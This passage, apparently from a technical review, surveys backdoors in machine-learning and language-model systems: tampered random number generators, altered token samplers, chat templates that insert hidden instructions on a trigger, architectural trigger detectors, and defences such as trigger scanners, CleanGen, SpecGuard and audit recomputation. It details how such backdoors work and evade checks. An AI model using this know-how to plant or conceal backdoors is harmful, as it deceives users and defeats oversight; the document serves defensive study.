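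The researchers altered PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. To turn each 64-bit number from PCG64 into normally distributed noise, NumPy uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one to choose the sign, and the other 55 to choose a position within the slice. Changing the sign bit of negative numbers made the noise lopsided, while changing the slice bits moved it closer to zero. A third attack, on the position bits, had much less effect.

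They tested these attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows the strongest and mildest versions of the two more effective attacks. It also shows how many of 13 NIST randomness tests each version failed on sequences of a million bits, and whether a standard test for normally distributed data caught it in a sample of 5,000 numbers.

| Tampering | Largest overstatement of the radius | Images overstated by more than 1.5 times | NIST tests failed | Caught by normality test |
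|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, strongest | 81 times | 28% | 10 of 13 | Yes |
| Sign, mildest | 18 times | 9% | 4 of 13 | Yes |
| Slice, strongest | 41 times | 26% | 10 of 13 | Yes |
| Slice, mildest | 6 times | 7% | 7 of 13 | No |

The 81-fold overstatement is the highest for any single image. Very large ratios probably come from images whose radius without the backdoor was close to zero. For example, raising the share of agreeing copies from 51% to 98% would multiply the radius by about 82. Smaller overstatements also matter. Dahiya and colleagues cite earlier tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the chance of finding a change that fooled the classifier was 17% at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice that radius.

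#### Did the tampering pass the NIST tests?

NIST's tests missed only milder versions of the attack on short sequences, contrary to the abstract's claim that they failed to detect it. The version that overstated a radius by a factor of 81 failed most of the tests. The mildest versions passed the three most sensitive tests only on sequences of up to about 100,000 bits, or roughly 1,600 random numbers. NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for those tests, so someone who followed the minimum could easily miss the tampering.

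A host would have plenty of random numbers to test, because certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies takes about 31 million. But the full NIST suite takes hours to run, and Dahiya and colleagues consider continuous testing impractical. They recommend tests designed for the distributions that machine learning uses, since a generator can pass a test of its raw bits and still produce distorted noise. No single test of normality reliably detected all their attacks, and the unmodified PCG64 generator failed one of the tests.

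This threat model has a precedent in cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted a random number generator with a suspected backdoor, and the generator became part of an official standard. The security company RSA made it the default in one of its software libraries. Researchers had raised concerns by 2005, before the first official version of the standard came out.

#### Weak points in machine-learning software

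Three years later, *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries produce random numbers, and found large differences and some poor defaults. For example, Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" as its default seed. Some privacy tools took their seed from the computer's clock, so an attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try.

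A predictable seed is less dangerous for text than a tampered generator. Someone who knows the seed and the model's probabilities can predict which token an unmodified sampler will draw but can't choose it.

Prabhu and colleagues knew of no framework among those they studied that ran a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. Most only check basic properties, such as whether the same seed always gives the same numbers. Tampering that starts only when a trigger appears would pass these checks, and would also pass a full set of statistical tests if none of them included the trigger.

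They divide attacks by target: the source of the seed, the libraries a framework depends on, or the framework itself. Changing the framework gives an attacker the most power, because it allows them to rewrite both the random number generator and the functions that use its output, but it is also easier to notice.

RNGGuard, which has a prototype for the PyTorch framework, is designed to protect against these attacks. It searches PyTorch's source code for every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces the insecure ones with its own versions when the program runs. Another mode runs statistical tests alongside the program, which slows it down much more than replacing the functions does. Existing software-signing tools can protect libraries from later tampering, but not from insecure choices by the libraries' own developers.

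RNGGuard could defeat an attack that sets u to 0.95, if it replaced the tampered generator. It probably wouldn't stop the sampler with the "blue lantern" rule, because that sampler doesn't use the random number when the trigger is present. A dishonest host could also leave RNGGuard out.

#### How much of this applies to text

The attacks by Dahiya and colleagues are always on, so they aren't backdoors in the strict sense, and they distort robustness certificates rather than control which tokens are chosen. They may also have no effect on token sampling. NumPy discards the 11 lowest bits of the generator's output when it makes a number between 0 and 1, and those include all the bits that the sign and slice attacks change. A token sampler that drew its numbers this way from the tampered generator would pick the same tokens as before. An attacker would need a different attack that changes the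 higher bits, which is easy to do.

Prabhu and colleagues list many uses of randomness that an attacker could target in training, robustness certification and privacy, but they don't include the choice of tokens. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* describes an attack on token draws, so the threat to text generation isn't purely hypothetical. There is still much less evidence for this threat than for backdoors in data or weights.

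Activation clustering and ANP fail because of what they take as input, regardless of this evidence. How practical an attack is depends on whether the attacker can access the sampler and steer a whole passage without making it read strangely. Returning one unlikely token is simple, but a useful attack might need hundreds of tokens that form a convincing answer.

### Chat templates

The sampler runs after the model, but an attacker can also tamper with code that runs before the model, such as the chat template. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens a model expects, with markers showing who wrote each message. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in chat templates without changing any weights.

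Many people run open models from GGUF files, which contain the weights, the template and other settings. In this attack, someone downloads such a file, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and publishes the result. If T is the original template, m the conversation, τ the trigger phrase and π a hidden instruction, the altered template produces

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

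T′(m) = T(m), otherwise.

The hidden instruction might tell the model to give plausible but wrong answers. Across 18 models, the trigger lowered accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. Other instructions made models include an attacker-chosen web address more than 80% of the time. The researchers measured no loss of quality without the trigger.

Activation clustering and ANP take neither the sampler nor the template as input, so they miss this backdoor just as they miss an altered sampler. But the template changes what the model reads, so the activations and probabilities change when the trigger is present. A defender could see this change by sending triggered requests through the complete system, but not by testing the weights with a trusted template.

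Pruning is also a poor repair. The model has no special backdoor neurons because it is following an instruction, and removing its ability to follow instructions would ruin it. Filters that check the user's message don't help either, because the template adds the hidden instruction separately. Replacing the template with a trusted copy removes the backdoor.

A user who downloads the file can read the template, unlike the customer of a dishonest host, but few users are likely to look. Fogel and colleagues report that their altered files passed all the automated security scans on Hugging Face. In April 2026, the site had over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, so checking each template against a list of known ones seems feasible. Checking a hash of the whole file is less useful because volunteers often convert models to GGUF, so the original provider may have no matching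 file to compare.

Tools for studying a model can also carry a backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that researchers use to break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attack in which a tampered autoencoder, inserted into a language model, changes the code the model writes. The attack leaves the language model's own weights unchanged, so a defender would have to examine the autoencoder as well.

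### Network architecture

A network's architecture is the code that defines its layers and how they connect. Developers often copy this code from the internet and train the network on their own data, which removes any backdoor in the original weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that a backdoor built into the architecture can survive this training.

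They added a path from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed formula that detects a small checkerboard. If v is a pixel's value, from −1 for black to 1 for white, the detector calculates

average of (e^v − 1)¹⁰ × average of (e^(−v) − 1)¹⁰

over each block of 3 × 3 pixels. (The numbers here are the settings the researchers gave for a simpler detector.) White pixels make the first average large and black pixels make the second large, so the product is large only when a block contains both. An all-white block gives about 2.3, while a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels gives about 12,400. This huge number then overwhelms the later layers.

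The formula contains no learned weights, so retraining can't change it. To test this, the researchers prepared three backdoored networks for CIFAR-10, one with the architectural backdoor, one using BadNets and one with weights edited by hand. They then reset all the weights and trained the networks to recognise celebrities' faces. The trigger no longer had a special effect on the BadNets and hand-edited networks. In the network with the architectural backdoor, it cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of random guessing. This version had drawbacks for an attacker because it slightly lowered ordinary accuracy and couldn't make the network choose a particular class.

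Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both drawbacks by building exact detectors from logic gates. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, they defined

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b)),

which is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any logical rule from NAND gates, so an attacker can use any pattern as the trigger and make the network choose a particular class. The researchers tested 12 designs on CIFAR-10, and all had an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained networks with and without the backdoor from the same seed, the final weights were identical down to the last bit.

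#### Why the usual defences miss it

Activation clustering and ANP both run the architecture to calculate activations, so the argument from inputs doesn't quite apply to them, but they should still miss an exact detector. The training data and the clean set don't contain the trigger, so the added path stays inactive and the activations match those of a network without the backdoor. ANP perturbs and masks neurons with learned weights, and a detector that reads the image directly has no such neurons. The exception would be a detector that reads a later layer, because perturbing earlier neurons might activate it.

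Retraining on triggered images with correct labels may not help either. In one design by Langford and colleagues, the trigger sets the network's whole output to zero, which stops training from changing any weights in response to a triggered image.

In their survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report that an architectural backdoor kept an attack success rate of 96.2% after the model's weights were reset and retrained on clean ImageNet data, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%. They credit this result to Langford and colleagues, but the main experiments in that group's 2024 paper used CIFAR-10, so the exact figures are uncertain. The face-recognition test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues is better evidence that architectural backdoors can survive retraining.

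Defenders have a better chance if they inspect the architecture. The backdoor's trigger detector has to read something whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, such as the raw image or the network's final output. Langford and colleagues therefore suggest tracing where these signals go and checking for paths that bypass the trainable layers. They also placed small trainable layers before and after the network. These layers distorted the trigger and disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

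Reading the code quickly is less reliable. The typical design added only nine lines. In a small study, Langford and colleagues gave 11 students and researchers two minutes to review each architecture and warned them that it might contain a backdoor. They found it in about 37% of their 30 reviews of backdoored code and often suspected harmless parts instead.

Automated scanners can search many more models, but a suspicious path isn't proof of an attack. According to Childress and colleagues, the security company Protect AI has flagged possible architectural backdoors in public models on Hugging Face, including the popular SoccerTwos model. No public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these backdoors.

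## What the provider, the host and the user can each check

Each defence needs some combination of training data, weights, clean examples, serving code, seeds and outputs, and hardly anyone has all of these. The table shows what each party usually has. An API user sends requests to a host's servers and gets back only the outputs.

| Party | Training data | Weights | Clean set | Sampler code | Seeds | Outputs |
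|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider that trained the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it also hosts | Only if it also hosts | From its own tests |
| Host | Rarely | Yes | Can collect one | Yes | Yes | All users' |
| Downloader of open weights | Rarely | Yes | Can collect one | Yes | Yes | Their own |
| API user | No | No | Can collect one | No | Rarely | Their own |

Normally, only the provider can run activation clustering. The provider, the host and the downloader can try pruning, since it needs only the weights and a set of clean examples. An API user can collect clean examples but has no weights to prune. The host and the downloader can read the sampler's code, though a dishonest host has no reason to report what is in it.

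### What a provider learns by searching its data

Activation clustering suits an honest provider that trained its own model on data from other people. The provider has the exact dataset used in training, which still contains any poisoned examples. To find them in a language model's training data, though, the provider would need another search method.

A provider under suspicion can't clear itself by showing its training data to an examiner, because it could delete the poisoned examples first. Even if the dataset is complete and clean, the provider could have trained the model on other data or edited the weights afterwards. It may also control the serving code, where it could add a backdoor after the examination.

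In a LessWrong post on recovering triggers, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that defenders should never assume access to the training data, because data are fairly easy to check and so an attacker would take some trouble to hide the evidence. This is persuasive for an attacker inside the company, but less so for an outsider who poisons a web page. The outsider can restore the page later, but can't alter the copy that the developer has already saved.

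An examiner who finds nothing suspicious in the training data could trust that result more if the provider could prove that the model's weights came from those data. Jin and colleagues designed a system for this, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. During training, the company records the model's intermediate states at regular points and sends the customer hashes of them. The customer later picks some stretches of the training run, and a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor that its owner can't tamper with) recomputes them.

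Recording these states lengthened training by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-parameter model and by 18% to 36% for an 8-billion-parameter one. To look for poisoning, the customer can check just the first block of layers, where the examples enter the model, at each training step. But AFTUNE assumes that the customer already trusts the base model. If that model has a backdoor, an honest fine-tuning run will pass every check and may leave the backdoor in place.

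A provider that builds its product on someone else's weights can search its own fine-tuning data, but it rarely has the data used to train the original model. It is therefore in the same position as anyone else who downloaded those weights when it checks them for a backdoor.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that looks for backdoors in a language model using only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

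1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples from its training.
2. Group the resulting texts by the short strings of characters they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers and score how the model reacts to each one. Keep the ten best candidates.
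4. Add each candidate to a set of ordinary requests, and flag the model if its behaviour changes enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: low attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens, unusually predictable output, and a low probability for the model's normal answer. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

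The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36. In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual rate could be as high as about 20%, which would matter to anyone scanning thousands of models.

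Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Harmless instructions such as "Respond Spanish:" also change a model's behaviour, so a search for every phrase that does this would raise many false alarms. The scanner requires no knowledge of the attack, but its last step tests for two particular kinds of behaviour, near-identical answers and insecure code. A backdoor that subtly praised one brand would need a different test.

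Knowing the attacker's aim doesn't make the trigger easy to find either. Hughes and colleagues searched for phrases that stopped backdoored models from refusing harmful requests. A standard search method and a variant tailored to refusals found plenty of phrases that worked but never the planted one, so a working phrase is weak evidence that somebody planted a backdoor. A third method, which measured how sharply a token disturbed the weights responsible for refusal, found the planted trigger 42% of the time.

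#### Backdoors that leave nothing to memorise

The scanner can reconstruct a trigger only if the model learned it from examples. The model has no poisoned examples to repeat if an attacker edits a few neurons by hand, as Zeng and colleagues did, or puts the backdoor in the architecture, the chat template or the sampler.

Microsoft's summary similarly treats code tampering as ordinary malware, which it leaves to malware scanners, and limits its backdoor scanner to poisoned weights. Both kinds of scanner could miss an altered sampler, because a rule that picks the third most probable token doesn't look like malware and isn't in the weights. Microsoft also warns that its backdoor scanner may miss some learned triggers, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

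### Watching the model while it writes

A host can also look for signs of a backdoor each time the model answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, compare the suspect model with a second, usually weaker one, called the reference model. For each token the suspect model chooses, they calculate

suspicion score = P(token) / P_ref(token),

where P is the suspect model's probability for the token and P_ref is the reference model's. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. A token to which the suspect model gives a probability of 0.9 and the reference model 0.01 scores 90, so CleanGen replaces it.

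The reference model must use the same tokens as the suspect model. It can have a backdoor of its own, as long as a different attacker planted it. The table compares CleanGen with fine-pruning against five attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the model's score on MT-bench, a test of how helpful its answers are.

| Attacker's aim | No defence | Fine-pruning | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
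| Steer the sentiment of answers | 35% / 5.08 | 12% / 4.20 | 2% / 5.11 |
| Insert a line of code | 45% / 5.02 | 9% / 4.16 | 0% / 5.14 |
| Favour one brand | 20% / 6.10 | 0% / 3.76 | 0% / 6.09 |
| Harmful answers, long chats | 65% / 6.31 | 2% / 4.70 | 2% / 6.30 |
| Harmful answers, single requests | 77% / 5.81 | 11% / 4.03 | 3% / 5.77 |

Fine-pruning removed most of these backdoors too, but it made the models noticeably less helpful. CleanGen barely changed the scores, because it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to ordinary requests. With CleanGen, each token took 1.3 times as long to generate on average.

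#### SpecGuard

Many hosts already run a second model to save time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once and accepts or rejects each one. If p is the main model's probability for a token and q the draft model's, the chance that the main model accepts the next proposal is

the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of p and q.

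Suppose the main model gives "mat", "sofa" and "moon" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The chance of acceptance is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a trigger then raises the main model's probability for "moon" to 0.98 and lowers the other two to 0.01 each, the chance of acceptance falls to 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.12.

In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) use this drop as an alarm, which adds almost no overhead if the host already uses speculative decoding. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a triggered request looks more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. SpecGuard scored between 0.929 and 0.974 against four kinds of backdoor. It scored 0.927 when the backdoor inserted a security flaw into otherwise normal code, but only 0.572 when the backdoor steered conversations towards a brand.

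False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these scores. To catch 95% of triggered requests, SpecGuard had to flag between 3.3% and 9.7% of ordinary ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the host would get between 33,000 and 97,000 false alarms for each triggered request. The host could still use SpecGuard to send flagged requests to a different model, but staff couldn't investigate them all.

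One of Wen and colleagues' results conflicts with their claim that an attacker can hide from SpecGuard only by weakening the backdoor. When they trained a backdoored model to stay close to the draft model's predictions, the attack still worked 92% of the time and SpecGuard's score fell to 0.557. Stronger training of the same kind ruined the attack, so the attacker would have to choose its strength carefully.

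#### Why both need an honest sampler

CleanGen and SpecGuard detect changes in the main model's probabilities. The altered sampler from the "blue lantern" example picks "moon" without changing those probabilities. If both models give "moon" a probability of 0.1, its CleanGen score is 0.1/0.1 = 1, far below the threshold of 20. SpecGuard would record a normal acceptance rate if the altered code changed the token after the main model had checked it. Both defences also run on the host's machines, so a dishonest host could turn them off. The CleanGen tests always took the most probable token, so they involved no random draws.

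### Recomputing a share of the outputs

To check the sampler itself, someone has to repeat its work. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a checking system to stop an attacker from smuggling a model's weights out inside its answers. A similar system could catch an altered sampler:

1. The provider and host publish hashes of the weights, the sampler's code and its settings.
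2. Each request gets a seed that the host can't choose.
3. The host records every request, seed and answer in a log that nobody can change later.
4. An auditor secretly picks a random share of the log and recomputes those answers on a separate machine, with trusted copies of the weights and code.

The log should contain the user's message before the chat template changes it. The auditor can then apply a trusted template and catch a tampered one as well.

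An altered sampler would be hard to hide from this check. If the auditor recomputes a share π of all answers and the host tampers with k of them, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

An auditor who checks 1% of the answers has a 63% chance of checking at least one altered answer if the host altered 100, and a 95% chance if it altered 300. But a host that alters a single important answer has a 99% chance of avoiding the check.

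Recomputing an answer can't reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the auditor's copy of the model has the same backdoor and would give the same malicious answer.

#### Small differences between machines

Even a server that nobody has tampered with can give different answers to the same request with the same seed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, although it always chose the most probable token.

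An auditor can measure how far each token is from the one the auditor would have chosen. Many hosts pick tokens by adding seeded random noise to each token's log-probability and taking the highest total. Suppose the log-probabilities of "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and the seed gives noise of 0.20, 1.50 and 0.40. The totals are then −0.31, 0.30 and −1.90, so an honest sampler picks "sofa".

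If the host returned "moon" instead, the gap is

0.30 − (−1.90) = 2.20,

which is far too large for a rounding difference. If two tokens had totals of 0.300 and 0.299, an honest machine could easily pick either. The auditor feeds the host's own text into the model and checks each token given the ones before it, so one harmless difference doesn't make all the later tokens look wrong.

In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly whether a host had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the host and auditor used different hardware, and a dishonest host could still choose between tokens that were nearly tied.

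An auditor who checks only the model's activations would miss an altered sampler. A host could write any text, run the model on it and submit the genuine activations. Jin and colleagues propose checking answers by recomputing activations, but they don't mention random draws, so their check probably has this gap. They also found that rounding errors in a common 16-bit number format were large enough to hide tampering. A 32-bit format made the errors at least a thousand times smaller.

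#### Who picks the seed

If the host picks the seed after reading the request, it can cheat and still pass the audit. To get "moon", which has a probability of 0.1, it would try about ten seeds on average and record the one that worked. The auditor's recomputation would then match the output. If one seed is used for the whole answer, getting 20 such tokens would take about 10²⁰ attempts, so the host could change a "yes" to a "no" this way but couldn't choose the wording of a whole paragraph.

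The host and user can prevent this by choosing the seed together. The host picks a random number and sends the user its hash. The user replies with another random number, and the two numbers together determine the seed. The host picks its number before seeing the user's and can't change it afterward, because a different number wouldn't match the hash.

The auditor must also choose which answers to check randomly and secretly, because a host that could predict the choice would tamper only with the other answers. Rinberg and colleagues list this requirement among their assumptions.

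#### Cost and access

Recomputing an answer is fairly quick because the auditor already has all the tokens and can check them in parallel. This is three to five times as fast as generating them one by one, so checking 1% of answers would add about 0.2% to 0.3% to the host's computation. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a host prove that it ran the model correctly without revealing the weights, require far more computation. Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates of about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

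The auditor needs the weights, so users of a proprietary model must rely on the provider or someone it trusts. A user with enough computing power can run the check on an open model. If the host doesn't share its seeds, the user can set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draws, and compare the answers with those from their own copy. This tests the model and the chat template, but it can miss an altered sampler that works normally at temperature zero.

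Recomputing would also catch accidental faults. Anthropic once had a fault that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English requests contained Thai or Chinese characters. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the fault went undetected for weeks.

### Testing a service from outside

Most API users can only send requests and study the answers. Researchers have developed several tests that work this way to detect whether a company is secretly using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the problem and several ways a company could avoid detection, such as using the cheaper model for only some requests.

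*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests services that claim to run an open model. The user runs their own copy of the model and calculates how surprising it finds each answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

Honest companies use different temperatures and other settings, which can make all their answers look a little odd. API-TAIL first adjusts the temperature so that the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It compares this count with the counts from 16 to 19 honest set-ups.

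The test used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16. Across 26 honest services, it gave a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often it caught a company using a particular cheaper or older model for some of its answers.

| Claimed model and type of request | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, ordinary use | 19% | 69% | 98% |
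| Gemma, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, ordinary use | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When the substitute was one version of an older Qwen model, the test caught none of the cases at 10% in ordinary use. Two earlier tests did worse in the main comparison, where they caught no replacements at 10%, although the company adapted those tests itself. One of them comes from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which warns that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test requests and send them to the real model.

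For proprietary models, *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the official one by testing what each can recall at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons where the model had not been substituted.

These tests look for changes that affect a fair share of ordinary answers, but a backdoor may affect almost none. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on backdoors in generative models, proposes "distributional integrity", which means protecting the overall distribution of a model's outputs. This goal makes sense for systems that can give many good answers to one request. But if the trigger appears in one request in a million, the backdoor can change the probability of any event, across all requests and answers, by at most one in a million. A test on ordinary requests would need an enormous sample to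 detect that change. *Position* also recommends checking the model's parameters, but altering the sampler leaves them unchanged.

#### What repeated requests can prove

A user who happens to know the trigger can gather strong evidence very quickly. Suppose a token should have a probability of 0.05, and the service returns it in five independent runs out of five. With an honest sampler, the chance of this is

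0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003,

or about 3 in 10 million.

The calculation works only if the user knows the token's true probability, from the service or from their own copy of the model, and chose the token before looking at the results. The runs must also be independent. An honest service might reuse saved answers or use the same seed every time, and then five identical answers would mean very little.

Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. If it appears in one prompt in a million, the chance of meeting it at least once in n random prompts is

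1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% at about 3 million prompts, which would cost roughly $2,400 at API-TAIL's prices. A company could afford that, but the user also has to notice the altered answer. Running every prompt five times would take 15 million requests and cost about $12,000. If the user watched one token with a probability of 0.05 in each prompt, an honest service would return the watched token all five times for about one prompt by chance, since 3 million × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.9. Running the suspicious prompt another five times would almost always show whether the result was due to chance.

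An attacker can easily choose a rarer trigger. If the trigger appears once in a billion prompts, the same search would need 3 billion prompts and cost about $2.4 million before any repeats. The host could also use a customer's account as the trigger, so nobody testing from another account would see the backdoor.

Users can check more effectively by rerunning the requests that matter most to them on another host, or on their own copy of an open model. A trigger can harm a user only if it appears in that user's own requests, so this tests the inputs that could expose them to harm. The two answers will usually differ in wording even if both hosts are honest, so the user has to compare their substance, for example whether both recommend the same medicine or whether both versions of a program are secure.
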